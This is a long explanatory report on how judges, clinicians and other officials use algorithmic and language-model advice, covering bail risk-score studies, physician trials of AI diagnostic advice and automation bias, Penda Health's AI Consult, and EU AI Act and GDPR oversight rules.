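Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions in 2011, hoping to jail fewer people, but judges kept the discretion to override them. According to a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reported in The Intercept (2020), the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) find that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%,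 whereas it would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations.

In a 2019 working paper on Kentucky, which De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, the economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in counties with more white residents also followed the tool's recommendations more. According to Cheng and colleagues, the resulting bail decisions were more racially unequal than either the judges' earlier decisions or the tool's recommendations.

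Suppose a tool recommends release without bail for 100 Black and 100 white defendants with the same score. If judges override the advice for 40 of the Black defendants and 30 of the white ones, they create a 10-point gap in release without bail, even though the advice was identical. In Allegheny, overrides narrowed a gap because the scores differed so much between the groups. Frequent overrides can therefore reduce or increase inequality, depending on how unequal the advice was.

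In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright later separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it, using a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that this happened even where the prediction stayed the same. In Albright's interpretation, a lenient recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, who can share the blame with the algorithm if the defendant commits a crime.

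### The outcomes nobody sees

Kentucky's judges may have had good reasons for their overrides. Checking this would require knowing whether the people they detained would have missed a hearing or been arrested again if released (both count as *misconduct*). Court records show this only for defendants who were released.

A judge who notices real warning signs will detain the riskier defendants within each score. An evaluation that assumes detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score will therefore underestimate the risk of those detained and fail to measure the judge's skill in identifying them.

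Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, get around this by comparing judges who receive similar cases. Some judges are more lenient than others, so a defendant whom one judge detains resembles somebody whom another releases. An invented example shows the main idea. A court assigns cases more or less at random, and three judges each see 100 defendants with the same score:

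| Judge | Defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 12% |
| B | 80 | 16% |
| C | 90 | 18% |

The misconduct rate rises by 2 points for every 10 additional releases. Extending this trend suggests that a judge who released all 100 defendants would see a rate of about 20%, which estimates the risk for the whole group.

By that estimate, about 20 of Judge A's 100 defendants would commit misconduct if released. Of the 60 she released, about 7 did, so the other 13 must be among the 40 she detained, a rate of 32%. She was better than chance at picking out the riskier people, since detaining people at random would have led to a misconduct rate of about 20% among those released. The shortcut would have put the rate among the detained at 12%, implying that she prevented only about 5 cases.

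A judge can do better than chance and still do worse than the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm would have released this whole group and instead detained 40 defendants with higher scores, 40% of whom would have committed misconduct if released. It would have prevented 16 cases, compared with the judge's 13, with the same number of detentions.

The method depends on cases being assigned to judges at random. It also needs some very lenient judges, because if nobody releases more than 70% of a group, the line beyond that point is a guess. The line can also be misleading if lenient judges are better at choosing whom to release.

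Angelova and colleagues studied bail decisions in a large American city. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Kosuke Imai and colleagues avoided some of these assumptions by running a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which they describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The order in which cases arrived determined whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that does not take race or gender into account. It rates the risks of missing court and of new criminal activity on separate six-point scales, and gives a yes/no flag for new violent crime. A separate set of rules turns these into a recommendation, which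 the judge can follow, modify or ignore. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the person's job and family.

Imai and colleagues found that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The later paper *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* uses the same trial to examine whether the scores made those decisions more accurate. Here the unseen outcome is what a person who had to pay cash bail would have done if released without it.

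Random assignment makes it possible to compare the two groups without knowing how people required to pay bail would have behaved if released without it. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without the scores, the judge releases 700 without bail, and 100 of them commit misconduct. With the scores, the judge releases 720 without bail, and 102 of them commit misconduct. Because the groups are alike on average, they contain about the same number of people who would commit misconduct if released without bail. The judge with the scores has therefore released 2 more of these people without bail and spared 18 more people an unnecessary bail payment. What the remaining people would have done affects both groups equally, so the comparison gives the difference in errors between the groups but not the judge's total number of errors.

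*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) used this method and found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy. The algorithm's recommendations alone would generally have done worse than the judge. This seems to contradict the finding about the 90%, but the studies used different tools and courts, and one judge in Dane County could easily be among the better ones. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the trial ran for 30 months and that the analysis by Imai's team covers a single judge.

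A newer trial in Utah may show more about what judges know that risk scores leave out. *Triage Score* (2026) uses the trial's data to compare judges alone, judges with the score and the score alone, and also analyzes the text of the police affidavits.

### Why discretion helped some officials and not others

Officials in all these systems had information that the algorithm lacked. An Allegheny screener talks to the person making the report and can read the family's records. A judge has the affidavit and hears what people say in court. But officials may not give this information the right weight. Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that the judges who outperformed the algorithm made more use of relevant private information, while the others overreacted to striking events. The buyers at the car-parts retailer showed a similar split between new and established products.

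Staff sometimes override a risk score because they are judging something other than what the tool predicts. The Allegheny tool predicts outcomes over two years, while many of the staff think their job is to establish whether a child is safe now. One caseworker considered a dirty home a risk but not an impending danger. Stapleton and colleagues compare grading staff on the tool's targets to judging a player at a game "they are not actually playing". Wisconsin law likewise directs judges to consider ties to the community as well as the risk of misconduct. Such differences make low accuracy weaker evidence of poor judgment, but they can also be used to excuse almost any override. An agency that wants to evaluate discretion first has to decide what its staff should be trying to achieve.

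Officials get limited feedback on their decisions. Before Allegheny introduced its tool, screeners did not learn what happened to families after their recommendations, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. Judges learn about only one kind of error. They see released defendants who commit crimes and return to court, but they cannot tell which detained defendants would have behaved well. A judge who learned only from the visible mistakes would become steadily stricter.

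Blame is uneven in the same way, since the public hears about crimes by released defendants but rarely about needless detentions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Scrutiny made them follow the algorithm more, but misconduct hardly changed. In Allegheny, pressure came both from managers, who counted the overrides, and from investigators, who complained about pointless cases.

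If nine judges in ten do worse when they override the risk score, a court could make more accurate decisions on average by barring all overrides, but it would lose the corrections made by the remaining judge. It could instead show judges estimates of how their own overrides turned out, including how the defendants they detained would have behaved if released, which judges never get to see. These estimates would require many cases per judge and reasonably random assignment of cases, and a small court may have neither.

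## Doctors advised by language models

The risk scores in bail and child-welfare cases come as a number or a recommendation, usually without reasons. A language model, software trained on large amounts of text to write replies to what a user types, gives its advice in sentences. The doctor in the emergency department could enter her patient's temperature, pulse and white-cell count and get back a paragraph containing a diagnosis of sepsis, an argument for it and a recommended antibiotic. She always sees the diagnosis and the argument together. She can also ask why a viral infection is less likely.

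Unlike a feature attribution, a language model's argument for its answer comes from the model in the same way as the answer, and it can sound plausible even when the answer is wrong. Its wording also conveys confidence. "This is most consistent with sepsis" may sound as sure as a score of 90%, but sentences worded like this aren't guaranteed to be right nine times in ten.

### Second thoughts about chest pain

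*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors change their decisions after reading advice from a language model. Fifty US-licensed physicians watched an actor describe tiredness and breathlessness after a walk, looked at a heart tracing and answered four multiple-choice questions. Before each answer, they could consult any source except a language model. Afterwards, they received advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, and could change their answer. On the first two questions everyone read the same prepared reply, and on the last two they typed their own queries.

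Scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. The gain was about 0.7 of a question in both groups, so the advice did not appear to add to any racial or gender bias. Much of the gain came from the question of what to do first. Only 12% of physicians initially chose the right answer, full-dose aspirin and referral to an emergency department, while 62% chose an urgent stress test within two or three days and 26% would have sent the patient home for a week.

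The study randomised which actor each physician saw, but all 50 physicians got the advice. Some might have improved just by thinking again, and without a comparison group, we can't tell how many. GPT-4 received a written summary that mentioned the abnormal heart tracing, which some physicians had missed on the image, although Goh and colleagues doubt that this explains the gain. The researchers chose a case on which the model gave good advice, so the study didn't test whether physicians would also revise their answers after bad advice.

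In the free conversations, some physicians pasted in the whole question and others checked their own beliefs. One believed a particular blood-pressure drug was unsafe in this case and asked whether it was, and another asked why a certain drug combination was not the right answer. Such queries can expose a weak argument, but a leading one may simply produce agreement. Scores improved less on the two questions with free conversation than on the first question, but they had started higher, so the study cannot show whether conversation works better than a fixed reply.

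ChatGPT's advice changed over time. When the researchers repeated the prompts on the versions available in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test, the mistake most of the physicians had made at first. A hospital that approves a language model based on a trial may be using a different model under the same name a year later.

### Access to a better diagnostician

An earlier randomised trial, also with 50 physicians, compared GPT-4 with conventional resources on open-ended diagnosis. Access to the model made hardly any difference. Sánchez reports that physicians scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

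Later trials were more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises them, reports that physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about managing patients but took longer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to different ways of working with an AI, and diagnosis improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Sánchez concludes that AI has not improved open-ended diagnosis, but this looks too pessimistic because the review counts only the first GPT-4 trial as randomised evidence on the question. At best, the three trials found that physicians did better with the AI than without it, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

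People who know less may gain more from a language model's advice. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. Students who don't recognize the disease have little reason to hold on to their own answer.

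### Planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, from June to August 2025 with physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. One group got error-free suggestions, while the other got suggestions into which the researchers had deliberately inserted clinically significant mistakes.

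All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. About 70% of each group consulted the model. The group whose model advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other group.

So the course did not fully protect physicians from flawed suggestions. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without a model, which makes the size of the harm hard to judge. Suppose physicians would score 75% unaided, 85% with good suggestions and 70% with flawed ones. The trial would then find a gap of 15 points, but only 5 of them would be harm from flawed suggestions. The other 10 would be the benefit of good ones. But roughly three in ten physicians never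 consulted the model, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average difference.

The follow-up trial uses ChatGPT-5.1. Its registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning using behavioral nudges*, describes a test of showing doctors the model's baseline accuracy together with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The colours could backfire when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, as confidence scores did in the income-guessing experiment by Behzad and colleagues.

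GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models by late 2026, so the gains in these trials are a poor guide to how much a newer model would help. The result for planted errors probably applies better to newer models, because the researchers decided what the physicians read. A newer model should make such mistakes less often, but physicians are unlikely to catch a larger share of them, since a long run of good advice gives them less reason to look.

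### A written case for the wrong diagnosis

Unlike the Qazi trial, which compared good advice with bad, a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 compared advice with and without a written rationale. Lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin lesions from images with different kinds of help, including an AI's diagnosis alone and that diagnosis with a rationale written by a language model. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the results.

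An explained diagnosis raised lay participants' accuracy by 13.4% when it was right and lowered it by 21.1% when it was wrong. A wrong diagnosis without an explanation lowered accuracy by 14.6%. DHInsights does not specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. In either case, if the gain and the loss start from the same accuracy, explained advice raises lay users' accuracy on average as long as it is wrong in fewer than about 39% of cases (13.4 / (13.4 + 21.1)).

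Adding a rationale to the bare diagnosis lowered accuracy by a further 6.5 points when the AI was wrong, but raised it further when the AI was right. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, an extra gain of only 0.7 points in the other 90% would be enough to break even. Rationales could therefore improve average accuracy while making users worse at catching errors. This happened with the used-car buyers who saw explanations for all of GPT-5.1's verdicts, so the pattern is not confined to older models.

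The rationales also made lay participants more confident, often regardless of whether the AI was right. In contrast, the rationale brought physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy. Their accuracy rose by 17.7% with the rationale and 25.8% with the bare diagnosis, but this difference was not significant. DHInsights describes physicians as harder to persuade when the rationale conflicted with their own judgement. However, *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses shown, although the explanations contained serious errors.

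### Sources the doctor can read

Participants in the chest-pain study asked for citations. These seem a better safeguard than a rationale because the doctor can read something the model did not write. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) with CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then writes an answer with links to what it found.

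Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer that CORA had generated using Meta's Llama-4 Scout, along with its sources. They judged whether each source supported that answer, regardless of what they thought of the answer, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

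The informative cases are those in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both:

| Physician's view of the sources | Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians thought a source supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer about two-thirds of the time. Paying attention to the sources was still sensible, because in this set of cases CORA was right 84% of the time when a source seemed to support it (121 of 144) and 67% of the time when none did (50 of 75). Apparent support works much like a confidence score, in that it helps physicians judge whether an answer is right but can mislead them when the answer is wrong.

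The counts also imply that the physicians trusted CORA too little overall. They started with 521 right answers out of 736. If they had copied CORA every time, they would have lost 48 of those and gained 171 others, for an accuracy of 87.5% instead of the 82.6% they achieved. Much of the shortfall came from 33 right answers from CORA that they rejected because they saw no support for them.

The 35% figure is based on only 23 decisions, and the physicians themselves judged which answers had support. Physicians already persuaded by CORA may have read its sources more generously. An experiment that randomly attached better or worse sources to the same answers would show whether better sources make the answers more persuasive.

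Links may matter less for accuracy as models improve. On multiple-choice questions for which CORA found enough evidence, searching raised the accuracy of Gemma 3, the weakest of five models, from 76.9% to 85.5%, but GPT-5's only from 92.7% to 93.0%. On questions from case reports published after the models' training, Gemma 3 gained 22.7 points and GPT-5 gained 3.4. With a strong model, links may therefore change what the reader believes more than they change what the model answers.

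### Fewer people admit that they don't know

All these measures require the user to have an answer to keep or abandon. A doctor who is unsure may instead order a test or call a specialist. In a preprint that IBM Think reported on, Valerio Capraro and co-authors studied how AI advice affects whether people withhold an answer. They asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

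In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, accuracy fell from 27.5% for people working alone to 9.2% for people with access to AI, while confidence rose by a factor of 2.5.

The low accuracy follows from the choice of questions. Answering more often would be reasonable if the advice were usually right, and the participants mistakenly treated it as though it were. When wrong answers cost them money and declining cost nothing, they sought or followed the advice less often and were right more often, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. The effect also occurred when the advice appeared on the screen without a request, as it does in many search engines and medical records.

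It might help if the software stated its uncertainty in the same sentence as its answer, but Capraro and co-authors tested neither this nor source links. Their questions were also trivial and the sums of money small. A physician who could be sued for a wrong diagnosis might keep more of their doubts.

### A false label and sixty patients

Capraro's participants answered only six questions. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether people learn how far to trust a system when they use it for longer and see what happens to their patients. The study used a simulated classifier, not a language model. In the first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately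 learned whether the patient recovered.

The labels did not predict the drug's effect, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with it and 20% without it. Yet physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating was 50 for both. Afterwards they rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable".

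The physicians' own choices helped to hide the error. At those treatment rates, the average physician would have seen about the following:

| AI's label | Treated | Recovered with the drug | Untreated | Recovered without the drug | Recovered in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 19.4 of 30 (65%) |
| Barely sensitive | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 14.4 of 30 (48%) |

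More of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered because more of them got the drug. A physician who compared only the groups' overall recovery rates would have concluded that the AI was right. Comparing just the treated patients in each group would have exposed the mistake, but physicians had to think of doing so and remember the results. They also saw only about three untreated patients in the "highly sensitive" group, too few to learn how such patients did without the drug. Their rating of 69.5 is close to the 70% who recovered with the drug, as if they had not subtracted the 20% who would have recovered anyway.

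In a second experiment, the drug helped nobody, but the physicians still generally trusted the labels and failed to recognise that it was useless. Experience can therefore fail to correct misplaced trust even when feedback is immediate and complete. In practice, feedback is usually slower or less complete, as it was for the bail judges.

The setting was artificial, and the anonymous online participants had no patient history or knowledge of the disease to weigh against the label. But language models could produce the same trap, because a label such as "likely to respond well" changes whom the doctor treats, whichever software wrote it.

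### A safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, uses AI Consult, a language model tool that comments after the clinician has written something down. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who says the tool helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home.

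The first version, in 2024, gave feedback only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The version from January 2025 runs in the background. Whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the record to GPT-4o. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can open or ignore. A red window marks a serious concern that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician can keep the original decision.

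Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had it then judged a sample of the records. The published reductions imply roughly these error rates in the main seven weeks:

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
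|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who judged the records. The authors worked mainly for Penda or OpenAI. The judges agreed only moderately better than chance. They saw only the records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

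At first, clinicians with the tool left red concerns unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same rate as in the comparison group, where the software recorded its alerts without displaying them. Penda then made the software faster, coached the clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. Their rate fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the comparison group. Clinicians still make the decision, but managers count how often they depart from the tool's advice, as managers did in Allegheny County. The count does not distinguish ignoring a good alert from rejecting a bad one.

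A green tick is only weak evidence that the treatment is correct. The judges found a treatment error in 34% of visits in which the last check of the treatment was green. If clinicians come to read the tick as approval, they may make omission errors like those made by the students in Skitka's experiment.

### Better notes, similar outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial that measured patient outcomes. The trial included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

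After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. At Kawangware, for example, the AI group had 329 patients and the other group had 24. A modest benefit is still possible, but the trial had too few failures to detect one reliably. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool.

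NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) bases its claim on expert reviews of 2,000 records, in which clinicians with the tool were more likely to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or in diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition.

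Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28.4%. Under-reliance was apparently a bigger problem than over-reliance, perhaps because the clinician has already decided, and may have told the patient, by the time the alert appears. A newer model could replace GPT-4o without other changes to the design, but since most of the alerts were already sound, better advice would probably help less than getting clinicians to act on it.

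### Learning from the tool or losing the skill

Clinicians who work with advice for months may learn from it or stop practising the tasks it does for them. Korom and colleagues found signs of learning. The share of visits in which at least one field raised a red alert when first checked fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed at 45–50% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool were making fewer serious omissions before any alert appeared, though some may have learned mainly how to write notes that avoid alerts.

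The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where image software marks possible growths while the doctor examines the bowel. Sánchez cites a study of doctors working without the software before and after it was introduced for routine use. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

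Even if the loss is real, the software could still be worth using. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, it raised detection by about 14 and 9 percentage points. A loss of 6 points in unassisted work would outweigh those gains only if doctors worked without the software in more than about 60–70% of procedures. This rough estimate combines results from different hospitals, but it suggests that the danger is greatest for doctors who move between clinics with and without it.

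The two findings may differ because the tools help at different times. A clinical officer in Nairobi makes an attempt before getting a correction, which is how people usually learn, while the colonoscopy software marks growths during the search. But Penda's clinicians still had the tool when the researchers measured their improvement. To find out whether they had kept the skill without it, Penda could hide the alerts from randomly chosen clinicians for a few weeks and compare their errors with those of colleagues who had never used the tool. The software can already record alerts without showing them, so this would need little new engineering, but patients would lose a possible safeguard during the test.

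## European rules on human oversight and explanation

Penda Health decided for itself which alerts its clinicians had to acknowledge and how closely managers watched their responses. In the European Union, two laws limit such choices. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions about people that software makes on its own. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for *high-risk* AI systems, which include credit scoring systems and many medical devices. It divides these duties between the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, and the *deployer*, such as the bank or hospital that uses it.

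### What an overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
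- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case
- intervene in the system's operation, or stop it safely with a button or similar procedure.

For a sepsis score, the provider might supply a list of the main inputs, examples of past errors and a note that the developers tested it only on adults. The provider might also include a way to dismiss the alert and a switch that turns the software off.

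*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the Act's "automation bias" as overtrust, but the Act refers to a behaviour, relying on the output automatically or too much. A provider that measured only trust could miss this behaviour, because people can follow an aid they doubt, as Skitka's students often did.

Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A regulator could read "effectively" as requiring results, and the provider would then have to show that overseers notice enough errors. If the word applies only to the system's design, a warning in the manual and a working override button might be enough. In the cockpit experiments, training about automation bias did not reduce omission errors, which gives little reason to rely on warnings.

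### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on camera with those in a database. The deployer may act on a match only after at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 matches, 900 right and 100 wrong. Each checker confirms 90% of the right matches and 30% of the wrong ones, and their errors are independent. One checker would let through 810 right matches and 30 wrong ones. If two checkers must both confirm a match, 729 right matches and 9 wrong ones get through. The second checker prevents 21 false identifications but also rejects 81 correct ones, which suits a rule meant to protect people from mistaken identity. In German mammography, where either reader can raise the alarm, a second reader increases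 both correct and false alarms.

A second checker helps less if both checkers find the same lookalike convincing. This is likely, because the software proposes matches based on resemblance. In Skitka's experiment, a second crew member made no significant difference, although those crews worked together rather than judging separately.

The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where authorities are among the most likely users of the technology. Two checks are not required in these areas if they are disproportionate under EU or national law. Police still may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on software that identifies people from recordings after the event, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

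### Instructions and staff

Article 13 covers the information that providers give to deployers. The instructions for use must describe the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the oversight measures. They must also help the deployer interpret the output. This resembles the information about performance, process and purpose that Lee and See thought could support trust. But the instructions go to the hospital, and the doctor who sees the alert may never read them.

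Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to follow the system's instructions for use, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a system listed in Annex III makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must also tell them that it is using the system.

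The article sets no minimum time per case and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A bank could therefore appoint well-trained overseers with full authority and still give them too many files to check. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the text does not state this explicitly.

### What applies in October 2026

The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on why a system is high-risk:

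| Type of system | Part of the Act | Start of the oversight duties |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, or justice and democratic processes | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, or their safety components, that need a third-party assessment, such as many medical devices | Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
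| Products such as machinery and aircraft | Annex I, Section B | No direct duties, because sector rules are to include equivalent ones |

The eight areas in the first row come from Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines AI systems*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that credit scoring of individuals is high-risk. Mammography software would normally belong in the second row. Cockpit aids, the subject of much early research on automation bias, belong in the third row. Software that recommends clothing discounts falls outside all three.

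A provider that puts a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling it under the old rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. For example, if a private hospital bought such a model in 2029, and the model first went on sale in July 2028, neither the hospital nor the provider would have to meet the new oversight requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

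Organisations already have a duty concerning their staff's knowledge of AI, but the Omnibus weakened it. They must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Official guidance on oversight is still incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, cover only which systems are high-risk. They are not binding, and the Commission plans further guidelines on the requirements. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, covers Article 14 but uses the 2024 text.

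There is also a draft European standard on oversight. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it as the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) in August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. According to DIN, the standard will contain requirements and guidance mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

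The word "solely" seems to exclude decision support, because a person makes the final decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited this exclusion in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to make their payments. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that its business partners made the decisions.

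The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. On SCHUFA's interpretation, only the lender had made a decision. The applicant could then not have obtained the reasons from either of them, because the lender did not know them and the agency, which did, would not have had to disclose them.

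So the legal test depends on reliance as well as formal authority. The court did not say what percentage of decisions must follow the score. If a lender refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score probably determines the outcome. This is less clear at 79 of 100, which is roughly how often supervisors in Allegheny County followed the default to investigate. Frequent agreement alone does not prove strong reliance, because clerks might have refused the same people without the scores. A lender could test this by having clerks judge a random sample of files with the scores hidden.

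The judgment gives lenders a reason to let staff exercise real discretion, because a decision that does not draw strongly on the score can fall outside Article 22. By contrast, Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that human involvement does not change a system's high-risk status under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act. The GDPR may change, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the proposed amendments as still under negotiation.

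### What an explanation must contain

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found the customer not creditworthy enough.

The court held that the explanation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. Showing how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation) could be enough.

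An agency that gives counterfactuals must choose which ones to show. Suppose a refused applicant would have passed with €300 more income a month, one fewer unpaid bill or a different postcode. If the agency mentions only income, the applicant will not learn that the postcode mattered. The duty to describe the principles actually applied should prevent this, but the applicant may be unable to tell what is missing. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

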